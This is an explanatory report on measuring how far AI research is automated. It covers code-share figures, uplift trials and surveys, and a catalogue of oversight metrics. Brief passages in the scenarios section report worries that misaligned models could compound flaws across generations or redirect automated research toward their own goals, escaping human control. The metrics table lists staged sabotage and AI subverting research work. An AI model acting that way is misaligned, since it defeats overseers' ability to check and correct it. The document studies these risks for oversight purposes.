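# Observable indicators of how far AI research and development has been automated

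## What does it mean for AI research to be automated, and how could anyone tell?

AI research automation, often called "AI R&D automation", is the use of AI to do some or all of the work of developing AI systems, from choosing ideas to analysing results. It can be slight, as when a programmer has a chatbot draft a function, or complete, as it would be if a laboratory's AI agents designed and trained its next model without staff. Frontier companies, which build the most capable models of the day, are trying to automate more of this work. OpenAI has announced that it wants a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

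In 1965 I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, argued that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. This process is now usually called recursive self-improvement, but people use the term loosely. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the definitions and found that some writers mean any feedback in which a model's abilities help make better models. Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, or for improvement that happens without people. METR's researchers abandoned it as a technical term. Two people could agree on every fact about a laboratory and still disagree on whether recursive self-improvement had begun there, so anyone who wants to track the process has to measure something narrower.

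### The work of building a model

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) draws on interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers, conducted for the research institute Epoch AI, and breaks their work into tasks. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) roughly follows that scheme and describes four steps: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results.

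AI research requires choosing which ideas to pursue, such as sparse attention, in which the model compares each word with only some of the others. AI can help a little by listing candidate ideas, or much more by ranking them. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), sometimes better than human experts did. With full automation, an AI system would decide what the laboratory works on and how many chips each project gets. Owen's interviewees thought this part of research was hard to automate. They spent relatively little time on it but considered it crucial to a project's productivity.

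To run an experiment, the team then needs code for the sparse version, data to train it on, and fixes for the bugs in both. AI already helps most at this stage. Coding agents, which are AI models that write and run code on their own, can turn a plain-language description into a working prototype. They can also produce training material. An employee of a frontier company told the workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for future models, far more than he could have made himself.

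Running an experiment can be as simple as starting a program, but at large scale it means splitting the job across many machines and watching for failures, sometimes for weeks. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's model, some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that was causing the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. This would normally have taken a person two to three days. Anthropic chose and reported this case itself, but it shows what automating this step looks like.

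Last, the team has to work out what the results mean. AI systems already draw the graphs, find patterns across runs and grade enormous numbers of model outputs. It is harder to decide whether a cheaper model is as good as the old one, or why it fails on certain documents. Owen's interviewees considered this judgement, along with choosing ideas, the hardest work to automate, because it requires reliable reasoning in entirely new situations.

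All eight expected that the work automated over the following five years would be implementation, such as coding and debugging. By 2026 AI did far more of that work than the more cautious of them had expected, but the boundary between what AI does well and what it doesn't is still roughly where they put it. Anthropic reports that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, and that large gaps remain in choosing goals. Automation also changes what researchers do. A researcher who no longer writes code may spend the day checking that an agent designed and ran the experiment correctly, a task that hardly existed before.

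### Task share, uplift and acceleration

People discussing automation often confuse three quantities. Task share is the fraction of the work that AI does, counted in lines of code, hours or tasks. Epoch AI's automation levels grade it task by task, from AL0 (AI adds nothing) to AL5 (AI works autonomously). Uplift is how many times as much work a researcher produces with AI tools as without them. Acceleration is how many times as fast AI capabilities improve as they would without AI help. A laboratory could have a task share of 80 per cent, an uplift of four and an acceleration of 1.3 in the same month.

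People often cite figures without saying clearly what they measure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 blog post, complains that Anthropic seemed to claim a fourfold productivity uplift from its Mythos model, but its public statements didn't make clear what the number meant.

Simple arithmetic shows how far task share and uplift can lie apart. Take a project of 100 working days, 80 of which go to work that AI can do ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8. The other 20 stay as they were, so the project takes 28 days and goes about 3.6 times faster. In general,

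speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that part goes. If AI did its part instantly, the 20 days would remain, so the speed-up can never exceed 5 however large s becomes. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up (p) | Speed-up if that part goes 10 times faster | Speed-up if it goes 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
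| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | none |

With very fast AI, nearly all of the speed-up comes from automating the last part of the work. Raising the automated share from 50 to 90 per cent multiplies the speed-up by about five, while raising it from 99 to 100 per cent multiplies it by eleven.

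The formula takes the parts of the work in fixed proportions, so that no amount of extra code makes up for thinking that nobody has done. In a note on researcher uplift, METR (2026) relaxes that assumption. Its model divides a researcher's time between coding and everything else, and adds an elasticity of substitution, σ, for how readily more of one makes up for less of the other. With the same letters as above, and p now the share of time that went to coding before AI,

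uplift = [p·s^(σ−1) + (1 − p)]^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0 this is the bottleneck formula. For p = 0.8 and s = 10, the uplift is 3.6 at σ = 0, 4.9 at σ = 0.5, about 6.3 as σ approaches 1, and 8.2 at σ = 2. σ is towards the high end for a researcher who can try fifty variants instead of thinking hard about which one to try. METR's researchers do not know which value fits AI research, so they work through a range. The same speed-up in coding could therefore produce quite different uplifts.

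Automating AI research may not accelerate AI progress. Progress depends on data and on chips for experiments and training as well as on researchers' labour, and faster researchers still have to share the same chips. If half of a year's gain in capabilities comes from extra computing power and half from better methods, doubling the pace at which methods improve raises the total gain by only half. Methods may also get harder to improve once the easy gains have been made. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that more automation may therefore be needed just to maintain the current pace.

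*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for the strong case, self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up while human labour, computing power and all other outside inputs stay fixed. A 1 per cent rise in compute efficiency (how little computing power AI needs to reach a fixed level of performance) must raise the pace of further improvements by more than 1 per cent. This response combines the direct effect of old discoveries, which may make new ones harder, with the indirect effect of more capable AI doing more of the research. If the response is smaller than 1 per cent, growth slows down.

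That condition does not specify who does the work, so Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Progress could slow even if AI did all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish automation from automatability. Even if AI could match human researchers at equal cost, companies might keep employing people because of regulation or because new tools spread slowly.

### Three scenarios

The measures are ultimately meant to help people tell which future is coming. Anthropic describes three, which can be called the stall, human-directed and closed-loop scenarios. In the stall scenario, AI progress levels off while today's abilities keep spreading through the economy. This might happen because more computing power and data don't produce good research judgement, or because chips and electricity run short. In the human-directed scenario, AI does most of the research, but people still set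 directions and judge results. In the closed-loop scenario, AI systems build their own successors without human help, people move to oversight and verification, and the pace depends largely on the supply of computing power.

Anthropic considers the stall unlikely and thinks its own data point to the human-directed scenario. At the Georgetown workshop, some participants expected rapid progress towards very advanced systems, while others expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle this disagreement, since each side can explain away evidence against its view.

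One difficulty is that the scenarios differ both in who does the work and in how fast capabilities grow, and one does not determine the other. Toner and colleagues describe a "fizzle", in which AI takes over more and more of the research but the research yields too little to drive further gains. AI would then be doing a large share of the tasks while progress nearly stalled. They also describe an "expanding pie", in which researchers keep finding that progress needs new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make. People would then remain central to the work even if progress were very rapid.

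How people could lose control of AI depends heavily on which scenario holds. In a closed loop, flaws can pass from one generation of models to the next. Anthropic warns that the rare cases of misalignment in today's models, where a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. Several workshop participants worried that AI agents might redirect an automated research process toward their own goals. In the human-directed scenario, people still judge the results and can catch these problems, though they have more output to check and less time to check it. A stall would give governments and societies the most time to adapt.

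### A catalogue of measures

Chan and colleagues proposed fourteen metrics in March 2026, the fullest list in this literature. They chose the metrics to cover the extent of automation, AI progress (including whether safety research keeps up with capabilities research), and oversight, by which they mean that people understand the research process and exercise informed control over it. They are particularly concerned with the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. They sort the metrics into four groups by how a laboratory would collect the data: experiments on AI systems, surveys of staff, monitoring of work as it happens, and records of the laboratory's organisation, spending and rules.

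| Group | Metric | Target | Sensitivity of the data, as Chan and colleagues judge it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experimental | AI performance on research tasks | Extent, progress | Low |
| Experimental | AI compared with people and with human-AI teams | Extent, progress, oversight | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | Share of staged sabotage that oversight systems catch | Oversight | Low to moderate |
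| Experimental | Tests for misaligned behaviour | Oversight | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | Yearly improvement in compute efficiency | Extent, progress | Low to moderate |
| Survey | Staff views on AI use and productivity | Extent, progress, oversight | Low |
| Survey | AI involvement in high-stakes decisions | Extent, oversight | High |
| Operational | How researchers divide their time | Extent, oversight | Low to moderate |
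| Operational | Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review | Oversight | Moderate to high |
| Operational | Incidents in which AI subverts real research work | Oversight | Moderate to high |
| Organisational | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Extent, progress, oversight | Moderate to high |
| Organisational | Division of computing power among uses | Extent | High |
| Organisational | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Extent | Moderate |
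| Organisational | Actions that AI may take, and the approval each needs | Extent, oversight | Moderate to high |

Chan and colleagues intend the metrics to be used together. An increase in AI involvement in high-stakes decisions may be harmless on its own, but there is reason to worry if defects in AI-generated work rise over the same months. METR (2026) similarly argues, in its work on surveys, that benchmarks, randomised trials, data from wide deployment and surveys miss different things, so each can fill gaps left by another.

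Chan and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their list of metrics. The most important for early warning is that many are lagging indicators, which record automation that has already happened. By the time they look alarming, much of the chance to respond may have gone. Leading indicators change before the work is automated. The main example is tests of AI on research tasks, since AI systems have to be able to do a task before a laboratory can hand it over. But test scores give only imprecise predictions about real laboratories, and the work for which tests would matter most has the fewest. At the time of their report, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for generating research ideas or for strategy and leadership. They expect little evidence of progress on such work until shortly before full automation, and suggest tracking how quickly AI advances from engineering to experiments to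 ideas as a partial substitute.

The other serious warning is that the metrics could miss the removal of the last bottleneck. AI could do nearly all of the research while progress still waited on one human activity, such as setting the overall direction. The metrics would then show heavy automation with little acceleration. If AI took over that activity too, progress might speed up dramatically while the metrics barely moved. Similarly, at the bottom of the speed-up table, one more percentage point of task share multiplies the speed-up by eleven. Those numbers are only illustrative, but a slow and steady rise in task share is not reassuring unless we also know what work humans still do.

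### Four tests for any measure

It makes sense to judge a proposed indicator partly by what it measures and how early it changes. A count of AI-written code is evidence about task share, but inferring uplift from it takes further assumptions, and inferring acceleration takes still more. Headcount, for example, may hold steady or even rise until late in the process, because people become more valuable while they are still the bottleneck. Toner and colleagues add that a company could sideline its researchers before it dismissed any.

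An indicator of automation is less reliable if it is easy to game. A laboratory can publish its strong test results and omit the weak ones, or require human approval for an AI system's actions on paper while staff approve everything without looking. Chan and colleagues note that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention, whereas Toner and colleagues expect some to share information selectively to attract investment. Because a company's figure could be biased in either direction, an outsider cannot correct it simply by lowering it.

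Much of this information is hard for outsiders to obtain. Chan and colleagues rate all five experimental metrics as low to moderate in sensitivity or lower, but they rate six of the other nine as moderate to high or high, including the division of computing power and the role of AI in major decisions. Outsiders can estimate a few of these from public sources, such as headcount from LinkedIn profiles. For most of the rest, they depend on what Toner and colleagues call "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

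## What does the share of code written by AI show?

Google and Anthropic both publish the share of their new code that AI writes. This is a task share for one kind of work, calculated by dividing AI-written code by all the code counted. The result can change by tens of percentage points depending on what counts as written by AI, what belongs in the total, and who gets credit when a person and a model worked on the same lines.

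### What goes into the fraction

Google's engineers have published an exact definition. Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, describe an autocomplete tool that suggests the next few words or lines while an engineer types. They measure its impact as

share = accepted characters / (accepted + typed + pasted characters)

where the accepted characters come from AI suggestions that the engineer took. Pasted text counts only if it is shorter than 1,000 characters and isn't a whole file. Over four weeks in March 2025, the share was 28.7 per cent. Without pasted text in the denominator, it was 70.6 per cent. Both results describe the same engineers in the same weeks. Together they imply that of every 100 characters, AI supplied about 29, while engineers typed 12 and pasted the other 59.

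There are reasons both to leave out pasted code and to count it. Copying old code isn't really writing it, but the code still ends up in the program, and AI may have written some of it. If an engineer copies a function from a chatbot, the function counts as pasted under this definition, which lowers AI's share.

The choice of denominator makes Google's early figures hard to compare. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reported in June 2024 that AI completed 50 per cent of code characters, excluding pasted text. Four months later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of new code (Fortune, 2024). A change of definition is a much more likely explanation than a halving of AI's contribution in four months.

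Counting characters suits autocomplete, but coding agents write whole files, so companies also count lines merged into the shared codebase or pull requests, which are sets of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check and merge. The choice of unit also affects the measured share. If an agent submits one pull request with 900 lines of routine tests and an engineer submits another with 100 lines that change how a model learns, AI has written 90 per cent of the lines but only half of the pull requests.

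None of these units settles whether code counts as written by AI when an engineer has half rewritten an agent's draft. Some companies label code that they consider AI-created. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company that labels whole pull requests this way, but they could not observe how it decided which ones to label. A Sonar survey of 1,149 technology professionals used a looser standard than authorship. Respondents estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" 42 per cent of the code they contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*.

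Outsiders have neither labels nor usage logs, so they have to infer authorship from the code itself or from traces the tools leave behind. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-generated Python functions and estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers, and finds traceable AI use in 17 per cent of pull requests by the end of the period studied. The same detection methods matched nothing in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so false alarms are probably rare. Missed cases are likely to be common, since developers can submit AI's code under their own names without leaving a trace. The 17 per cent is therefore best read as a minimum,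 and it doesn't cover the private code in which laboratories build their models.

### Google's and Anthropic's figures

The share of Google's code written by AI has tripled since October 2024. Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next ‘26*, put it at 75 per cent in April 2026, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn. He described this code as "AI-generated and approved by engineers", but did not say whether he was counting characters, lines or pull requests. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, had said in February that coding agents wrote nearly 50 per cent of the company's code, according to *Alphabet* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea. Google's figures may combine lines completed by autocomplete with whole files written by agents, although engineers delegate much less when they use autocomplete.

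Google's public figures may count pasted text, as Tabachnyk and colleagues did when they measured 28.7 per cent in March. Ta Nea reports a similar public figure of 30 per cent for April 2025. If Google kept that definition, the later rise reflects a large change in how its engineers work. However, the figure covers all new code at Google, including code for products unrelated to building AI models.

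Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. The newer figure is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90 per cent or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

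The press used both numbers. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* used the leaders' estimate in its headline and explained the difference in the article, while The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* used the measured share. Anthropic considers the 80 per cent figure conservative because its attribution system misses some of Claude's work, and because the remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically. If 10 of every 100 merged lines were of that kind, Claude's 80 would be 89 per cent of the lines written by Claude or a person.

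Researchers write a lot of scripts and experimental code that may never reach production. The measured figure leaves out much of this code, so the leaders' estimate covers more of the work relevant to tracking research. But the measured figure is better defined, and Anthropic does not explain how its leaders arrived at their estimate.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic also reports that its engineers now merge eight times as much code as they used to, but it gives two baselines. The introduction to its June 2026 article compares output per quarter with "2021-2025". Later, the article compares output per day in the second quarter of 2026 with 2024 alone. These can't both be exactly right, because Anthropic also says that output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. For example, if output in 2025 averaged twice the earlier level, eight times the 2024 level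 would be only 6.7 times the average for 2021 to 2025. The 2024 baseline is better because it predates the coding agents whose effect the comparison is meant to measure.

The choice of baseline matters less than how much useful work the lines represent. Anthropic says that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines measure quantity rather than quality. In a March 2026 poll, its research staff estimated their own gain at about fourfold. Anthropic adds that it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, which makes deliberate padding less likely, but AI can still produce longer code than the task needs.

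AI could in principle reach an 80 per cent share just by adding new code on top of what people already wrote. With the eightfold rise, an engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all written by hand, would now merge 800. Claude would have written 640 of these, and the other 160 would still exceed the engineer's entire daily output in 2024. However, some of those 160 lines will be automatically generated or Claude's unattributed work, and one Anthropic employee reports having written no code for about five months, so Claude has clearly replaced some human coding.

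For the same reason, it is a mistake to use a code share as p in the bottleneck formula, because p refers to the original working time and today's code includes work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors at Anthropic, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Those fixes raised Claude's share of the code, but they did not free four years of anyone's time, because the company would not otherwise have spent that time on them.

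### From code to finished software

Two studies compare the volume of code with other measures of output. Neither covers a frontier laboratory, but both use much better data than the laboratories have published.

A study followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's technology chief asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had reached 2.09 times their early-2025 level, and the share labelled as created by AI had risen from almost zero to about 90 per cent.

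Some of that growth might have happened without AI. To isolate AI's effect, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use the tools, relative to colleagues in the same month whose use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent. So a company could truthfully report that AI wrote nine-tenths of its pull requests when AI had raised the number per developer by about half. The estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools, and two stricter methods gave average effects of only 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows with use.

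A public target also gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. He et al. found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. These checks are good evidence against gaming, but the researchers say they do not show what the added code was worth. As output grew, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, and the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled.

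*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) comes closer to measuring finished work. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many of today's apparent non-users may be using AI privately. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

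| Measure of work | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions of the software) | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every stage between writing code and releasing software. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work in between, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, which is close to the bottleneck case of σ = 0. In four app marketplaces, they found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. Either the additional apps are poor or users need longer to find them, but the data don't show which.

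It is hard to know how far this carries over to AI research. An experiment's code may only have to run once, without a launch or a search for customers, so more of the increase in code could lead to more research. But each experiment also needs chips and someone to interpret the result. The GitHub study relies mainly on public projects, so it can't settle the question. Still, its results make it unsafe to assume that a laboratory with eight times as much code is doing close to eight times as much research.

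### Raising the share without automating research

A company can greatly increase the share of its code written by AI while people do as much of the research as before. It can leave pasted text out of the denominator, which would have more than doubled Google's figure. It can also improve the tool around the model. Tabachnyk and colleagues set out to increase the fraction of code written by AI, which they call a "proxy" for productivity. When they stored and reused earlier suggestions so that engineers saw more suggestions with less delay, the fraction rose by 41 per cent in relative terms. This improved autocomplete but gave AI no new research ability.

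Managers can also push up AI's share of code. Google has in some cases tied the use of AI tools to performance reviews, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. This gives engineers a reason to hand AI even small edits that would be quicker to type themselves. The share also jumps if agents do large routine jobs, such as moving millions of lines from an old programming framework to a new one, even though this work doesn't test any new ideas about how to train a model.

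### Near 100 per cent

The share of code written by AI was most informative while it was rising from a few per cent to most of the code, because engineers were handing over a task they used to do themselves. Near 100 per cent, the share can barely rise even if AI takes over more of the research. For example, a laboratory where researchers choose each experiment and describe it to an agent fits the human-directed scenario, but if AI writes all its code, it reports the same 100 per cent as a laboratory close to the closed loop, where agents choose the experiments as well. The figure could also stay at 100 per cent indefinitely if progress in AI stalled.

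The share of code written by AI no longer seems to be a useful measure at Google. In an October 2026 interview, Pichai called the 75 per cent figure "meaningless" because AI now deeply influences every part of the code that Google touches, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. "Influences" is a weaker word than "generates", so his remark does not mean that AI writes all of Google's code. He also said that Google was "pretty far from the end state" of recursive self-improvement, and described agents that help human researchers build models. By his account, AI can influence all of a company's code while people remain closely involved in the research.

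Pichai instead pointed to the four weeks after Google rolled out its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon. Engineers submitted 30 per cent more code changes in that period and had to reverse about a third fewer, according to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*. The drop in reversals is useful evidence about quality, which the share of code written by AI doesn't measure. But the number of changes is still a measure of volume, and Mint cautions that the figures don't establish how much of the improvement came from AI or whether it will last.

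## How much faster do researchers work with AI?

A count of code measures what people produced with AI, but estimating uplift also requires an estimate of what the same people would have produced without it on comparable work. Nobody can observe both for the same person in the same week, so researchers mostly either run trials in which pieces of work are randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, or ask people to estimate the difference.

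The results differ widely. A trial of early-2025 tools found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, while Anthropic's research staff estimated a year later that AI roughly quadrupled their output. AI improved a great deal in that year, but the two results also cover different people and kinds of work, and the methods have different biases.

### Three meanings of "faster"

People who get AI tools change what they work on, so the question of how much faster they work has more than one correct answer. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) distinguishes three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people could do the work they did before AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer their current work would have taken without AI. Uplift in value is how much more valuable their work has become, including the effect of changing what they do.

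In METR's example, a software engineer works eight hours a day and completes four documents and four pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. The same work now takes six hours, an uplift of 1.33. But the engineer still works eight hours, and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests. That would have taken twelve hours without AI, an uplift of 1.5. The value of the engineer's work rises by a factor between these two figures. The factor is 1.41 if value equals the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, which makes a mix of the two most valuable.

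The three answers differ more as AI gets faster. The last column of the table shows the answers if a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one.

| Kind of uplift | Pull requests 2 times faster | Pull requests 5 times faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On old tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| In value | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| On new tasks | 1.50 | 3.00 |

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the model behind this ordering, in which a person with limited time chooses how much of each task to complete. The old-task figure leaves out the benefit of switching to tasks that AI has made faster. The new-task figure counts those tasks at the full time they would have taken without AI, even if nobody would have spent that time on them. The ordering can fail if people misjudge where AI helps them.

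METR's researchers use the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a project website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI doesn't speed up the rest of the week's work, the whole week's work would have taken 3.9 times as long without it, though the research itself may hardly have advanced. Uplift in value is therefore the most relevant of the three for tracking AI research, and also the hardest to measure.

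### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Its 16 participants worked on large public software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI.

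The developers completed 246 tasks that took an average of about two hours each. Because they defined the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't appear more productive by writing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces. The trial therefore measured something close to uplift on old tasks.

Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI. The raw difference was 34 per cent, but AI happened to be allowed on slightly harder tasks, and the lower figure corrects for this. Developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and after the study they still believed the reduction had been 20 per cent. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting average reductions of 39 and 38 per cent respectively.

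The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, with or without AI. But they misjudged the effect of AI, even after doing the work. Screen recordings suggest that when developers used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions.

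Becker and colleagues found evidence that the developers' familiarity with their projects, and the size and complexity of those projects, contributed to the slowdown. They warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code. Earlier trials had found speed-ups of 21 and 56 per cent, but on artificial exercises, such as writing a very basic web server. An AI research team works partly in large shared codebases and partly in short experimental scripts, so neither kind of trial closely matches its work.

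The 2025 slowdown is now mainly of historical interest because the models and tools have changed so much. The mistaken beliefs matter more today because most newer estimates of uplift depend on what people believe.

### Why METR is changing the experiment

METR began a second round in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many developers were using coding agents. METR (2026) published the results the following February and reported that the trial no longer gave a reliable signal. The last column of the table converts each change in time into a speed, where 1 means no effect.

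| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Ten of the original group, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both later intervals include the possibility of no effect, but the estimate for the original group moved from a clear slowdown to a probable speed-up. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes that group's estimate as essentially unchanged. This appears to be an oversight, because the estimate changed sign.

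The larger problem was that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Leaving a task out of a trial can hide a large speedup. A developer might have nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. All ten take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, so AI makes the developer 1.9 times as fast. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial shows no effect. However, the 1.9 figure may overstate the gain in value, since the developer might never have spent 20 hours on that task.

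METR thinks its late-2025 figures probably understate AI's effect, but calls them "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speed-up. The selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but the missing developers are likely to include the heaviest users of AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred some people. The effect of the pay cut is hard to separate from that of growing enthusiasm for AI.

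Agents also made it hard for developers to report how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something else while an agent ran. The quality of the finished work sometimes differed between the two conditions. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do by hand, and one finished none of them.

METR is considering several other designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay could persuade more people to follow the rules. Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but would be less realistic than the original trial. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would reduce the withholding of tasks, but more people would refuse to take part, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

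### What staff estimate

Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as without AI. Anthropic specified that the comparison covered "the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". It expects the true uplift was "somewhat lower", because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and because METR has shown that developers can overestimate AI's effect.

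Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which covers the model's abilities and risks, reports that the estimates varied widely. Anthropic also estimates that an uplift of this size makes overall AI progress less than twice as fast.

If respondents took the word "regardless" literally, they were estimating uplift on old tasks, and their gain in value should be at least as large. If they instead estimated how long their current work would have taken by hand, their gain in value is at most fourfold. METR's researchers suspect that respondents to Anthropic's surveys tend to do the second. The poll's wording excludes whole projects that exist only because of AI, but a researcher could still count extra charts and checks within a project that would have happened anyway.

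METR's own survey shows how much the wording can change the answer. Between February and April 2026, METR questioned 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders. It asked about the value of their work in three ways: how many months equally valuable work would have taken without AI, how many copies of the respondent, all lacking AI, a team would need as a replacement, and what fraction of the value they could have produced without AI. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2. When METR asked the same people how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, the median was 3.

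Anthropic's higher figure may partly reflect a real difference, because its staff had a model that few outsiders could use and tools built for their own work. But they were also rating their employer's main product. METR's sample also has problems, since only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed replied, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to do so.

METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made their estimates more accurate or led them to overcorrect, or their work may suit AI less well. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. Its researchers also looked closely at seven respondents who had reported gains of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. The researchers could examine public work by two of the seven, and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

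Anthropic has also found that first impressions of its models were too favorable. In a separate survey of 18 staff, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspects these numbers would have fallen if it had talked the question through with respondents, as happened with the previous model. It also followed up on early claims that the model had made major research contributions by itself. The contributions were real, but smaller than people had first thought or different in kind. But Anthropic mainly checked claims of success, so it may have missed contributions that people undervalued.

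The 2025 trial gives a rough guide to how much self-reports can mislead. Its developers thought they were 1.25 times as fast with AI when they were really 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting the fourfold figure for the same error would give 2.7, but 16 developers using early-2025 tools may have made quite different mistakes from Anthropic's researchers a year later.

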